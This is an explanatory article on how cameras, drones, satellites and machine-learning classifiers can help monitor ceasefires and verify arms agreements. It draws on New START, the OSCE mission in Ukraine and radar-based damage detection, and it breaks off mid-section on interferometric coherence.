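# Using AI to monitor ceasefires and verify disarmament agreements

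## What a monitor of a ceasefire or arms treaty has to establish

A ceasefire is an arrangement in which a party to an armed conflict commits to stop fighting, temporarily or permanently. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021) puts the number reported in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020 at more than 2,200. An arms control or disarmament treaty limits or abolishes weapons that its parties own, usually in peacetime. Neither side can safely trust the other to keep its promises, so many agreements of both kinds provide for a monitor, made up of people, equipment or both, to observe what the parties do. Human observers did most of this work for decades. Cameras, drones, satellites and microphones now do part of it, but they produce more recordings than people can go through. This has led to interest in machine learning, which is software that learns from examples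 to pick out what matters.

Practitioners distinguish monitoring, which means observing conduct under an agreement, on site or remotely, from verification, which means judging whether a party has complied with a specific provision. The United Nations' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022) makes this distinction, and Kemp (2026) adopts it almost unchanged in *Enabling Peace*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy of how technology might help to monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine. For example, using a camera to record a tank crossing a field is monitoring. Verification starts when someone checks the map annexed to the agreement, finds that the field lies in a zone closed to tanks, and concludes that the crossing broke the agreement.

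Monitoring and verification have no set definitions, according to the United Nations text, and negotiators need to agree on what each word commits them to. Either task can also be done without the other. Buchanan and colleagues give the Philippines as a case of monitoring without verification and Northern Ireland as a case of verification without monitoring.

### What there is to check

A ceasefire monitor usually has to establish first who fired, with what weapon, and from where. It must then establish where troops are and whether the parties have withdrawn heavy weapons, such as artillery, as far as they promised. Some agreements also put weapons into storage, and someone then has to count them. In Nepal in 2006, the government agreed to lock away as many weapons as the Maoist rebels did, so a monitor had two stores to compare. Under an arms treaty, a monitor mostly has to establish how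 many weapons each party has and whether it keeps more at sites it has not declared.

A violation is an act that the parties have agreed to forbid, and their definition may depend on facts that no sensor can detect. In Western Sahara, a sand wall separates Moroccan forces from the Polisario Front, and United Nations guidance describes three zones on either side of it. Armed forces may not enter the first, a strip 5 km wide. In the second, which is 30 km wide, they may not fire weapons or move and reinforce troops. In the third, they may carry on with most routine activity, and may hold exercises if they tell the UN mission beforehand. The same column of lorries is therefore a violation in the first zone but probably routine in the third, and whether an exercise in the third zone is allowed depends on prior notice to the mission.

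Nuclear weapons treaties contain similar rules. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers. Under its rules, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so a monitor who accurately counted the bombs would have reached the wrong total.

Kemp advises negotiators to settle such matters in technical detail before anyone installs a sensor, because in ceasefires "ambiguity kills". That detail includes a lower limit on what monitors report, because he argues that reporting every burst of small-arms fire along a front of more than 1,000 km would be untenable.

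### Why adversaries want a monitor

Parties to a new ceasefire have good reasons to want a monitor. Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain current events, gave several in its account of why ceasefires such as the one between Israel and Hamas collapse. One side may have agreed to the pause only to regroup, or it may have meant to keep the peace and then seen a tempting opportunity to attack. Even where both sides want the fighting to end, mistrust alone can restart it, because each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for an attack. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

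Suppose that two armies, one north and one south of a river, agree to pull their artillery back 15 km. Both would be safer if all the guns were withdrawn. But if the northern commander leaves six guns in a wood while the south withdraws, the north can shell the river towns without facing return fire. The southern commander knows this and is tempted to keep a few guns in place as insurance. Then a shell lands in a southern village. The north may have ordered it, a gun crew may have acted on its own, or a third armed group that never signed the agreement may have fired in the hope of restarting the war. If the south wrongly assumes that the north ordered the shot and fires back, the north, knowing it ordered nothing, sees an unprovoked attack.

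A monitor could change each part of this story. If drones are likely to find the six guns, there is less reason to hide them. If the south can watch the northern guns leave, it has less need of insurance. If someone can establish within the hour where the shell came from, the south does not have to guess. These correspond to the three ways Fortna (2003) argues, in *Scraps of Paper*, that belligerents can make peace last: altering incentives, reducing uncertainty about each other's intentions, and managing accidents. Fortna tests this argument against the sceptical view that agreements merely reflect how likely the war was to resume anyway.

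How much a monitor can safely miss depends on the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has judged treaties by whether it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. One hidden missile would hardly be significant next to several hundred declared ones. A ceasefire monitor can safely miss much less. According to the UN guidance, complaints may spike just after the signing, and even minor infractions can quickly raise tensions.

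### Declarations, inspections and national technical means

Arms control has had half a century to work out its methods, and New START shows how the main ones fit together.

Verification begins with declarations. Each side told the other how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where they were, and then sent a notification whenever the data changed. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 notifications in the first eleven months. Declarations give each side specific claims to check, so it doesn't have to search an entire huge country, though a declaration by itself proves nothing.

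States do some of the checking through national technical means, the treaty term for their own satellites, radars and electronic surveillance. They run these systems with or without a treaty because they want the intelligence, but a treaty can protect them. Under Article X of New START, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to use concealment that would impede them, with exceptions for cover at missile bases and for shelters against the weather.

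Satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, because the warheads sit under a cover at its tip, but on-site inspectors can count them. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, New START was the first treaty that let inspectors do this directly, on short-notice visits. Over one eleven-month period, American inspectors made 16 inspections in Russia and Russian inspectors made 17 in the United States.

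New START combined notifications, satellites and inspections to track mobile missiles from Russia's plant at Votkinsk. Under the 1991 START treaty, American monitors had watched the plant continuously. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the new treaty instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch it come out. Each missile carried a unique identifier, which inspectors could check later at a missile base. A missile found at a base without a matching notification would have been evidence of cheating.

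Verification is weakest at sites that nobody has declared. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critique of the newer treaty, reproduces a list of about a dozen kinds of inspection and exhibition under the 1991 treaty, including "suspect site inspections", and criticizes the loss of most of the old provisions. Article XI of the newer treaty gave inspectors access to bases, other listed facilities and formerly listed places. Each side depended on its own satellites and spies to monitor sites that had never been listed.

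The 1991 treaty still had some of the strongest verification of any arms control agreement. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on criteria such as the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. The 1991 treaty scored about 59, New START about 57 and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19. They chose the weights themselves, so the exact figures matter little. By their account, the danger of the weapon explains only part of the spread, and the top scores went to treaties whose parties had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks of each other.

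Verification under New START broke down along with political relations. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 and halted inspections, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It also stopped its data exchanges and notifications, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, a date that Good Authority's *Good to Know* treats as the end of nearly half a century of such treaties between the two countries. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

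### From sensing to response

Under any agreement, information has to pass through the same five steps to be useful. A device or a person records something (sensing). A person or a system picks out an event in the recordings that may matter (detection). Someone establishes which party was responsible (attribution). The finding goes to those entitled to receive it (report), and they decide what to do (response). The Congressional Research Service divides the work similarly, into monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution, with the treaty language as the starting point.

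At the first step, permission matters more than machine learning, because a drone can only help if both sides let it fly. Kemp recalls that international monitors in Ukraine before 2022 found a fine line between what the parties considered monitoring and what they considered spying.

Software can help most with detection, because the work is repetitive and the volume of data is enormous. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, lists several uses being tried: spotting changes between satellite images, such as a base that has grown; sorting publicly available photographs to find facilities in operation; and distinguishing the tremor of a nuclear test from natural earthquakes. The idea is not new, and a book on arms and artificial intelligence appeared as early as 1987. In *Toward the Remote Monitoring of Armed Conflicts*, Sticher, Wegner and Pfeifle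 (2023) argue that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is now making automated analysis of satellite images of war "progressively possible".

Attribution is harder. Software can estimate where a shell came from or what kind of gun fired it, which narrows the list of suspects but does not establish who fired it or who gave the order. A party may also stage an attack on itself to blame the other. Under the United Nations guidance, attribution is a matter for an investigation with forensic experts, unhindered access and guarantees for the investigators' safety, all of which depend on the parties.

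Software can also help write the report, and Kemp suggests using AI to synthesise data from many sensors. Deciding who reads the report is a political choice. Kemp warns that if a monitor publishes lists of violations without naming the culprits, each party will quote the entries that suit it and blame the other. An expert at the workshops behind the study by Buchanan and colleagues said that an agreement should define violations exactly, but that those who oversee the monitors benefit from some freedom over which violations to make public, and when.

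The parties decide how to respond to a violation, often through a joint commission where they review incidents and settle disputes, with or without outsiders. Its members may ask for an explanation or demand that the offender correct the violation. In arms control, a state that remains dissatisfied can strengthen its own forces or, as a last resort, leave the treaty. Before any of that, somebody has to decide that the evidence amounts to a violation, which the Congressional Research Service calls "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". The evidence nearly always contains gaps, and the treaty's wording may not cover the case. Better detection narrows the gaps in the evidence but doesn't fix problems with the wording.

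### How a classifier raises an alarm

Much of the software at the detection step is some form of classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. To build one that finds artillery in satellite images, people first cut the images into small squares and label thousands of them by hand as showing a gun or not. The program calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each square, using a long formula with many adjustable numbers. At first these numbers are arbitrary, so the scores are too. Training means comparing each score with the label, changing the numbers slightly so that squares with guns score higher and the others lower, and repeating this until the scores stop improving. The builders then test the program on labelled squares held back from training, because a program can in effect memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones.

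Operators cannot act on a score such as 0.62 alone, so they choose a threshold, and any score at or above it raises an alarm. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 objects near the river are guns that should have left. With the threshold at 0.9, the program might flag 12 of the guns along with 5 tractors and lorries. With the threshold at 0.5, it might flag 18 of the guns and 90 tractors and lorries. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate (the share of real violations that the monitor flags) from 60% to 90%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate (the share of innocent objects that it flags) from about 0.5% to about 9%. Moving the threshold improves one rate only by worsening the other. Only a better classifier or better images can improve both. Where violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones.

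A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the object is a gun only if the builders have checked that about nine in ten objects with that score are guns. The score also doesn't measure whether a gun is a violation, because the people who labelled the squares marked guns, not violations. A monitor has to use the map and the text of the agreement to establish whether a particular gun was allowed to be there.

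The engineers also cannot set the threshold on their own. Each of the two armies on the river wants it low enough to catch hidden guns but high enough to avoid false accusations. The armies could agree on two thresholds, a low one at which the monitor takes a second look and a higher one at which it files a report with the joint commission. The second look need not be elaborate. Kemp mentions sending up a drone.

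## Cameras, drones and ground sensors in ceasefire missions

Ceasefire monitors used unattended sensors long before they could use machine learning. After the 1973 war, Egypt and Israel agreed to separate their armies in the Sinai desert, and the United States took on watching the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main way for an army to cross the middle of the peninsula. Its civilian Sinai Field Mission began work there in February 1976. Near the ends of the passes, the mission placed microphones, infrared detectors, seismic sensors that picked up footsteps and engines through the ground, and buried cables that responded to the weight of anything passing over them.

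An alarm showed only that something had moved, so someone in a watch station had to find the cause by eye and decide whether it was a permitted vehicle, an animal or an intruder. Most of the violations the mission reported were minor, and neither army tried to attack through the passes. The setting was easy by later standards, with two narrow routes, little traffic and two governments that wanted the arrangement to work. After Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979, the mission switched to checking whether they kept to the limits on their forces. A new peacekeeping body, the Multinational Force and Observers, replaced it in 1982.

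UN peacekeepers in Cyprus, who patrol a buffer zone between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, used cameras to make up for a cut in their force from 1,224 people to 860 in 2005. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes how the force placed six cameras in the centre of Nicosia, where violations were most frequent. Staff watched them from an operations centre that could send out a patrol. On Tiran, a small island in the Gulf of Aqaba, remote-controlled cameras replaced members of the Multinational Force and Observers altogether in 2022, according to Kemp. In both places, a few cameras watched a small area that the peacekeepers already knew well.

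### The OSCE mission in Ukraine

The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine covered a far larger area and relied far more on technology. It belonged to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states, including Russia and Ukraine, decide by consensus. In March 2014 they agreed to send unarmed civilians to report on a political crisis. Within months the monitors were reporting on a war between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed armed groups in the regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. Under the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, they also monitored a ceasefire and checked withdrawn weapons. *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) describes the mission as the world's largest dedicated third-party ceasefire monitoring operation. It grew from 100 monitors to about 1,000 by 2021, roughly 600 of them in the east, according to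 The Global Observatory's *Human or Machine?*.

Patrols missed much of the fighting. They stayed in after dark for safety, and in the third quarter of 2019 about 60% of the violations the mission recorded happened at night. Armed men often turned patrols back. In April 2017 a mission vehicle hit what was probably an anti-tank mine, and the explosion killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic. After that, patrols kept to hard-surfaced roads, with a few exceptions.

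The mission flew its first drone on 23 October 2014, about seven weeks after the first Minsk agreement. Several states had offered military drones with armed, uniformed crews. The OSCE's *A Peaceful Presence*, an official account of the mission's first five years, explains that accepting them would have undermined the mission's civilian character. The OSCE instead hired a company whose staff flew the aircraft and operated its camera, usually with one of the mission's monitors beside them to give directions. These long-range drones could travel 160 to 200 km, far enough to reach stretches of the Russian border that patrols could not. From 2016 they carried thermal cameras for night flights. In November 2015 the mission added small quadcopters with a range of 3 to 5 km and fixed-wing drones with a range of 15 to 30 km. Its own monitors learned to fly these from the roadside.

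Fixed cameras covered crossing points, places where fighting recurred, and areas both sides had agreed to pull back from. They stood on masts about six metres tall, many with a generator because the electricity supply was unreliable. By 2021, 25 cameras operated along a contact line of nearly 500 km, and they had detected more than 279,900 ceasefire violations since their introduction, according to the OSCE's *Technical Monitoring on the Contact Line*. Technicians visited each site at least twice a month and needed security guarantees from both sides before setting out. On one visit to Shyrokyne, near the Sea of Azov, they found that shrapnel had torn the mast.

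The United States and the European Union supplied the mission with satellite images from 2015. In 2017 the EU's satellite centre provided 510 products, such as descriptions of military equipment and comparisons of a site over time. They helped with places far behind the line, but often arrived too late for monitors to use in planning patrols. The mission also tested acoustic sensors in 2017 and 2018. Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka (2020), in *Technological Innovation in the OSCE*, found no clear success with these sensors and too little published information to evaluate them.

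The drones proved most useful for finding weapons. Giardullo and colleagues give the mission's figures for weapons that the parties had promised to withdraw. From July to September 2019, long-range drones found 44% of the weapons the mission reported, patrols 34%, small quadcopters 14%, satellites or other aerial images 7%, and medium-range drones 0.4%. A handful of expensive long-range drones therefore found more weapons than several hundred people on patrol, though the drones could fly over places that patrols could not enter.

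The mission recorded 316,397 ceasefire violations in 2016, 401,336 in 2017, 312,544 in 2018 and 299,633 in 2019. Monitors reached these figures by counting explosions and bursts of fire, so a single artillery exchange could add dozens of violations. One report from the town of Avdiivka in August 2016 listed 25 explosions of unknown type and numerous bursts of gunfire, all heard from a single position. The mission also counted only what its people and cameras were close enough to hear or see, so anyone comparing two years would need to know whether it had added cameras in between. The OSCE calls the totals indicative, meaning that they show where the fighting clustered and whether it was rising or falling, but are not a complete count.

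The mission evacuated its international staff after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. It had to close after Russia objected on 31 March to extending its mandate, because an extension required consensus (Wittkowsky 2022, *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions*).

### From footage to the daily report

On a normal day, the mission received 50 to 60 patrol reports, video from dozens of drone flights, camera feeds and satellite images. From 2018, the fixed cameras streamed live over an encrypted satellite link to a Technical Monitoring Centre in Kyiv that operated around the clock. Operators reviewed the video and extracted clips of ceasefire violations, sometimes hundreds in a day. In a separate unit, imagery analysts and mapping specialists studied the drone and satellite imagery. Patrols wrote down what they had seen and heard, and the officers who compiled the reports encouraged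 them to attach photographs, especially for contested findings such as the direction a shell had come from.

The mission cross-checked these sources and published the results on its website in a daily report, which by 2019 often ran to ten pages or more. The report for 10 December 2019, a typical one, tabulated dozens of violations that fixed cameras had recorded and more than a hundred that monitors had heard, with the type of weapon when monitors could identify it. Quadcopter images also showed anti-tank mines on both sides of the line, Ukrainian soldiers digging, and an excavator probably used to cover a trench.

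Raw footage normally stayed inside the mission, and its head, the Chief Monitor, decided what to release. In August 2018 the mission published a long-range drone's video of trucks driving into and out of Ukraine on a dirt road near the Russian border, at a place with no border crossing. More than 350,000 people watched it online. The mission's mandate did not allow it to name who had committed a ceasefire violation, even when it knew, but readers could often work this out from the location and direction of fire in the daily report.

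None of this needed machine learning, and the mission seems not to have used any to find violations. The published accounts describe operators cutting clips and analysts interpreting images. *Analysis for Peace* (Dorn and Giardullo, 2020) reports that mission staff had requested training in AI and machine learning, which some OSCE states were offering. The mission's big software project of those years was a mapping system that let people search and compare its information in one place.

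The United Nations also had trouble making use of drone video. When it first used its own drones, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2013, staff stored the video on hard drives, which they unplugged and stacked when full. Dorn and Giardullo found that in 2020 the UN still had no software that could retrieve every past image of a given place. Staff had to read through flight logs to work out when a drone had passed nearby, then look for that part of the video, if they could access it. In Mali, the German contingent sent its drone video to Germany, where a team of analysts took up to 48 hours to return an assessment.

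*Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, Grand-Clément's 2022 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, reviews 18 technologies, from radar to crowdsourcing. It concludes that ceasefire missions had used technology mainly to collect data and had made little use of tools to analyse it. It also finds that technology appeared less suited to verification than to monitoring.

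A mission that relies on cameras has to decide how much weight to give their evidence. In *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology*, Hug, the former deputy chief monitor of the mission in Ukraine, reviews the experience there and asks whether information from technology is more trustworthy than information from people. Kemp warns against ranking one above the other. If the parties treat video as the only proof, they may deny any violation that a monitor only saw or heard.

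### Attacks on the equipment

Both sides in Ukraine interfered with the equipment. In 2016 they shot at or jammed the mission's drones almost twice a week. Jamming drowns out the radio signals a drone uses for control or navigation, and can make it crash. In 2017 armed men seized a quadcopter at gunpoint. By the end of March 2019 the mission had lost 29 drones beyond recovery, including losses from technical failures. Nine of its long-range drones were lost or shot down in the first five years. Someone also blinded one of its cameras with a laser, which the mission attributed to the armed groups in Luhansk. The mission lost four cameras in 2020 alone.

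The first long-range drones could not fly in fog or freezing weather. After several had been shot down, the supplier ended the contract because the risk was too high. Long-range flights stopped for more than 18 months and resumed in March 2018. Later contracts made the contractor liable for lost aircraft, which must have affected the price. In 2018 the OSCE awarded drone contracts worth more than €26 million over two years.

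Kemp suggests that the parties attacked the machines because destroying a drone seems to do them less political damage than obstructing or hurting a monitor. It also lets them test how the mission will react. Technology lowers the risk to monitors partly because armed groups attack it instead. A mission therefore has to budget for lost equipment and expect the losses in places where someone has something to hide.

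Giardullo and colleagues report some concern that the parties were secretly watching the drones' video, which is harder to notice than a crash. If a drone films one side's howitzers for a monitoring report, the other side could use intercepted video to target them. Encrypted links can reduce that risk. The mission's fixed cameras had encrypted links, but the mission still faced the problem of showing that nobody had tampered with their recordings.

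### Warning civilians in Syria

While the operators in Kyiv were cutting clips by hand, a private company was using software to interpret reports of military activity automatically in Syria. Hala Systems launched Sentry there in 2016 to warn civilians of air strikes, not to monitor a ceasefire. Volunteers who saw a warplane entered its type, position and direction in a phone app, and acoustic sensors supplied more data. The software compared each sighting with earlier flights and strikes, and estimated which towns the aircraft might attack and when it might arrive. Warnings went out through messaging apps and remotely controlled sirens, usually a few minutes ahead.

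Hala estimated that these warnings reduced casualties by roughly 20% to 30% in heavily bombed areas. That is plausible, since a few minutes are enough to reach a cellar, but it is the company's own estimate and is hard to check. Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the siren. Casualties also depend on how heavily the air force bombs, which weapons it uses and how many residents have already fled, all of which changed during the war.

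Sentry shows that software can turn scattered sightings into a useful prediction within minutes. A ceasefire monitor would need a system with far fewer false alarms, and both sides would have to trust it. If Sentry sounded a siren for an aircraft that flew on, people lost some time in a shelter, whereas a monitor that wrongly reports an air strike has accused an army of breaking the ceasefire. Sentry also served people in opposition-held areas, so the Syrian government would have had little reason to accept its sightings as neutral evidence.

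### Designs for a front of more than 1,000 km

A ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine would have to cover a far longer line than the one the OSCE monitored. In 2025, Charap and colleagues measured it at about 3,300 km. The line of contact, where most of the fighting took place, made up 1,100 km of this, and most of the rest was Ukraine's northern border with Russia and Belarus. They calculated that monitoring the whole line in the traditional way would take around 220,000 peacekeepers at the density of the first UN force in Cyprus, about 67 per kilometre, and 412,500 at the density of the UN force in Lebanon after 2006.

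These figures are very rough, and Charap and colleagues do not present them as real requirements. Measuring the line without every small bend shortens it by about a quarter and reduces the figures proportionally. Peacekeepers also do much besides monitoring. But even a tenth of the lower figure would be 22,000 people, more than twenty times as many monitors as the OSCE ever had in Ukraine.

The RAND study therefore matches sensors to terrain. Several of its proposals use aerostats, tethered balloons that can keep a camera or radar in the air for long periods.

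| Part of the line | Proposed equipment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forests and wetlands on the northern border | Aerostats, satellite images | Ground sensors work poorly there, and the main threat is a build-up of troops |
| Chernobyl exclusion zone | Small and medium drones, uncrewed ground vehicles | Radiation endangers monitors |
| Open steppe, including most of the line of contact | Long-range drones day and night, smaller drones for trouble spots, radar on aerostats | The land is flat and heavily mined, and radar can trace fire to its source |
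| Towns and suburbs | Fixed cameras, acoustic sensors, aerostats | Residents may fear drones |
| Dnipro River | Long-range drones, aerostats, buoys with cameras and radar, uncrewed boats | The boundary runs through water and past small islands |
| Black Sea coast | Aerostats moored on shore, buoys, uncrewed boats | Monitors must mark and watch a boundary at sea |

Kemp proposes much the same layers for a 15 km wide buffer zone along the front, and adds some cheaper ideas. The UN has often marked withdrawal lines with painted barrels, and Kemp suggests markers with a light and perhaps a camera. Motion sensors around the perimeter of heavy weapons storage sites could detect anything going in or out. Seismic networks could give basic coverage of explosions across the whole area. He also suggests that a side that objects to either advanced sensors or human monitors should accept more of the other.

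Russia and Ukraine can already see much of this with their own drones and satellites. Charap and colleagues argue that a third party still needs separate equipment so that it doesn't have to take either side's word, and they compare this to giving the referee "better binoculars".

AI has a limited role in both designs. Charap and colleagues propose a fusion centre, an office that combines the data from all the sensors, and would use AI there to reduce the number of people needed to interpret it. Kemp would use AI in a similar centre, which could be in a third country. Without AI, a mission with one camera on every kilometre of the 1,100 km line of contact would need 110 operators at any moment, assuming each could watch ten feeds at once, and 330 to fill three shifts a day. It would need more to cover days off and watch drone footage. If software could pick out the few minutes in which something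 happened, far fewer people could do the work.

Neither design lets AI decide whether a violation has taken place. Both send serious incidents to a joint commission of the parties, and Kemp would have monitors and representatives of both sides visit the site together. Both are proposals, and neither includes a trial of the software on footage from a real front line, so it is not known how many events it would miss there or how many false alarms it would raise. Kemp cautions that the OSCE's experience is only a partial guide, because the technology has advanced quickly and both armies have become much better at disabling it.

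### Telling the monitor's drones from everyone else's

Drones now do so much of the fighting that they have become a problem for ceasefires. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research on 23 November, sets out the challenges and offers options for mediators, negotiators and monitors. For example, a soldier who hears a quadcopter overhead at night may be unable to tell whether it belongs to the monitors, is finding targets for the other side's artillery, or is about to drop a grenade on him, because the same commercial model can do all three. He risks destroying the monitors' equipment if he shoots and being killed if he waits.

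Cheap drones also make it easier to break a ceasefire without admitting it. Kemp points out that almost anyone can buy one and mount a single attack, or stage an attack and blame the enemy. The Minsk agreements tried to deal with this by banning all drones from the security zone except the OSCE's. Kemp proposes a similar ban on the parties' drones in a buffer zone, or at least a ban on flying them below an agreed height such as 3,000 metres. He would also have both sides move their air defences and jammers back until they could no longer reach aircraft over the zone.

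A rule that only monitors may fly drones depends on recognising their drones. The simplest proposal is to make these conspicuous with an agreed colour or symbol, flashing lights, a distinctive sound or a transponder (a radio device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity). Paint is of little use at night or at a distance, and anyone can copy it or imitate a plain radio signal.

For that reason Kemp also passes on a proposal for digital identification, in which each authorised drone would broadcast a rapidly changing signature. Digital signatures generally use a pair of linked numbers, called keys. The drone signs a short message, such as its identity and the time, with a secret key. Receivers on the ground hold a matching public key, with which they can check the signature but cannot produce one. Because the message keeps changing, an impostor gains nothing by replaying a recording of it.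 The parties would list the authorised drones on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard for any one party to alter unnoticed. A drone without a valid signature would set off an alarm.

Kemp presents this as a use of artificial intelligence, but the scheme is cryptographic and does not need machine learning. AI would be more useful for detecting unauthorised drones, which will not identify themselves. In Kemp's design, receivers along the edge of the zone detect unauthorised radio signals, supported by radar and by cameras that can zoom in on an object and follow it. The monitors' own signals would use a few reserved channels, so that monitors could, if authorised, jam an intruder without bringing down their own aircraft. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and radio jamming cannot stop them. Kemp's last resorts are anti-drone guns, interceptor drones and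 nets.

Identification would mainly keep gunners who want to respect the ceasefire from hitting monitoring equipment by mistake. It would also show gunners who want to blind the monitors what to aim at. The Minsk agreements allowed only the OSCE to fly drones in the zone, and the parties attacked its drones anyway. Kemp and the RAND study both recommend that the next agreement treat interference with monitoring equipment as a violation in itself. Enforcing that rule would require establishing who interfered, which is often harder with jamming than with gunfire because a jammed drone may simply fall. In its list of losses, the OSCE could describe the cause of some only as "assessed as likely jamming".

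## Finding fires, damage and weapons in satellite images

A satellite can cross a front line without anyone's permission, and the jammers that bring down monitors' drones cannot bring it down. But it passes over any one place for only moments at a time, and what it can record depends on its sensor.

| Satellite or instrument | What it records | Pixel width | How often it covers a place |
|---|---|---|---|
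| WorldView-3, SkySat (commercial) | Visible light and near-infrared | About 30 cm and 50 cm | When a customer orders an image |
| PlanetScope (commercial) | Visible light and near-infrared | 3 m | Nearly every day |
| Sentinel-2 (free) | Visible light and infrared | 10 m at best | Every 5 to 10 days |
| VIIRS (free) | Heat | About 375 m | A few times a day |
| Sentinel-1 (free) | Radar echoes | 10 to 20 m | Every 12 days with one satellite, every 6 with two |

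In photographs from optical satellites, an analyst can usually tell a tank from a lorry at a resolution of 30 cm per pixel. At 3 m a lorry covers about three pixels, and at 10 m it is almost invisible. Optical satellites record little of use at night or through cloud. They also photograph buildings from almost directly overhead, so their images can miss walls that have collapsed under an intact roof.

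Thermal instruments detect fires by their heat, day or night. They can register a fire much smaller than one pixel if it is hot enough, but they cannot show which house is burning. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) reports that these instruments often miss small fires in dense settlements. They also miss fires that start and go out between two satellite passes.

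Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and forms an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. But the free images are coarse and look like grey speckle to anyone without training. Software can extract more information from them by comparing many images of the same place.

### Comparing the strength of radar echoes

*Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Ballinger, 2024) proposed a way to find damaged buildings that is simple enough to work out by hand for a single pixel. Optical images were a poor fit for Ukraine, where the annual cloud fraction exceeds 60% in many areas, and a single set of sharp commercial images of the whole country would have cost about $13.9 million.

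The wall of a house and the ground in front of it form a corner that bounces a radar pulse straight back to the satellite. If the house collapses, the rubble scatters the pulse and the echo usually weakens. When a warehouse collapses, the echo can get stronger, because the flat roof deflected the pulse away from the satellite and the rubble sends some of it back. The method therefore detects damage as a large increase or decrease in the echo.

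Echoes also change with snow, rain and passing traffic, so the software compares each change with the pixel's usual variation. It takes about 30 images from the year before the war and about five from the two months after the date of interest. For each pixel it then calculates a t statistic, which in its standard form is:

t = (mean after − mean before) ÷ (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s is how much the echo typically varies from one image to the next (the standard deviation, combined over both periods), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images before and after.

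Suppose the echo from a house averaged −8 decibels before the war and −11 afterwards, and typically varied by 1 decibel. With 30 images from before the war and five from afterwards, the square root is about 0.48, so t is −3 ÷ 0.48, or about −6.2. The echo from a busy lorry park might also drop by 3 decibels, but if it typically varies by 4 decibels, t is about −1.6, which is unremarkable.

With this many images, t would fall beyond 2.7 in either direction by chance about 1% of the time. But the software calculates four values for each pixel, from two flight directions and two polarizations (orientations of the returning wave), and keeps the largest. Any of the four could make an undamaged pixel look damaged, so the error rate could approach 4%. The software then averages the scores within each building's outline and flags buildings above a threshold, which users can also set by testing it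 against known damage.

Ballinger tested the method on 633,199 buildings in 12 cities in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq. He compared its results with damage that analysts at UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre, had marked by hand on high-resolution optical images. The method's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.88 for Ukraine and 0.81 for Gaza. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged building scores higher than a randomly chosen undamaged one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With one threshold for all the cities, the method detected 73% of damaged buildings, and 40% of the buildings it flagged were damaged, with both figures weighted by building area.

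Half of the false alarms were within 31 m of a building that really was damaged, and about a quarter of all the buildings were smaller than a single pixel. That is accurate enough for an aid agency, but not for a joint commission trying to establish whether a shell hit a school or the barracks next door.

The method does much worse where there is little damage to find, as in a city under a working ceasefire. *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, the software package for the method, includes later results for 873,072 buildings. In Gaza in May 2024, with 57% of buildings damaged, its precision was 70%. In Kremenchuk, a Ukrainian city far from the front, UN analysts had marked only about one building in 900 as damaged. Precision there was under 3%, and the software missed about 97% of the damage. Its AUC in Kremenchuk was still 0.93, the highest of any city in the results. A few false alarms among thousands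 of intact buildings hardly affect the AUC, but they can easily outnumber the buildings that are actually damaged.

Training a model on local examples helps somewhat. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, did this with the same radar images and 50 decision trees, each of which sorts pixels by a series of yes-or-no rules. They also reran the t-test with stricter labels, because Ballinger had counted every unmarked building as intact even though the analysts might have missed damage to it or a shell might have hit it later. With the stricter labels, their model's AUC was 0.81 and the t-test's was 0.76.

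Dietrich and colleagues then raised their model's threshold until 90% of its alarms were correct, which lowered the detection rate to 46.5%. The model also placed a larger share of the damage in regions far from the fighting than the World Bank's estimates did. They think it mistook construction work there for destruction.

### Measuring coherence

Each pixel of a radar image also has a phase, which is the point in its cycle that the returning wave has reached when it arrives. Sentinel-1's waves are only 5.6 cm long, so a shift of a centimetre or two on the ground changes the phase noticeably. Interferometric coherence measures how consistently the phases in two images match across a small group of pixels:

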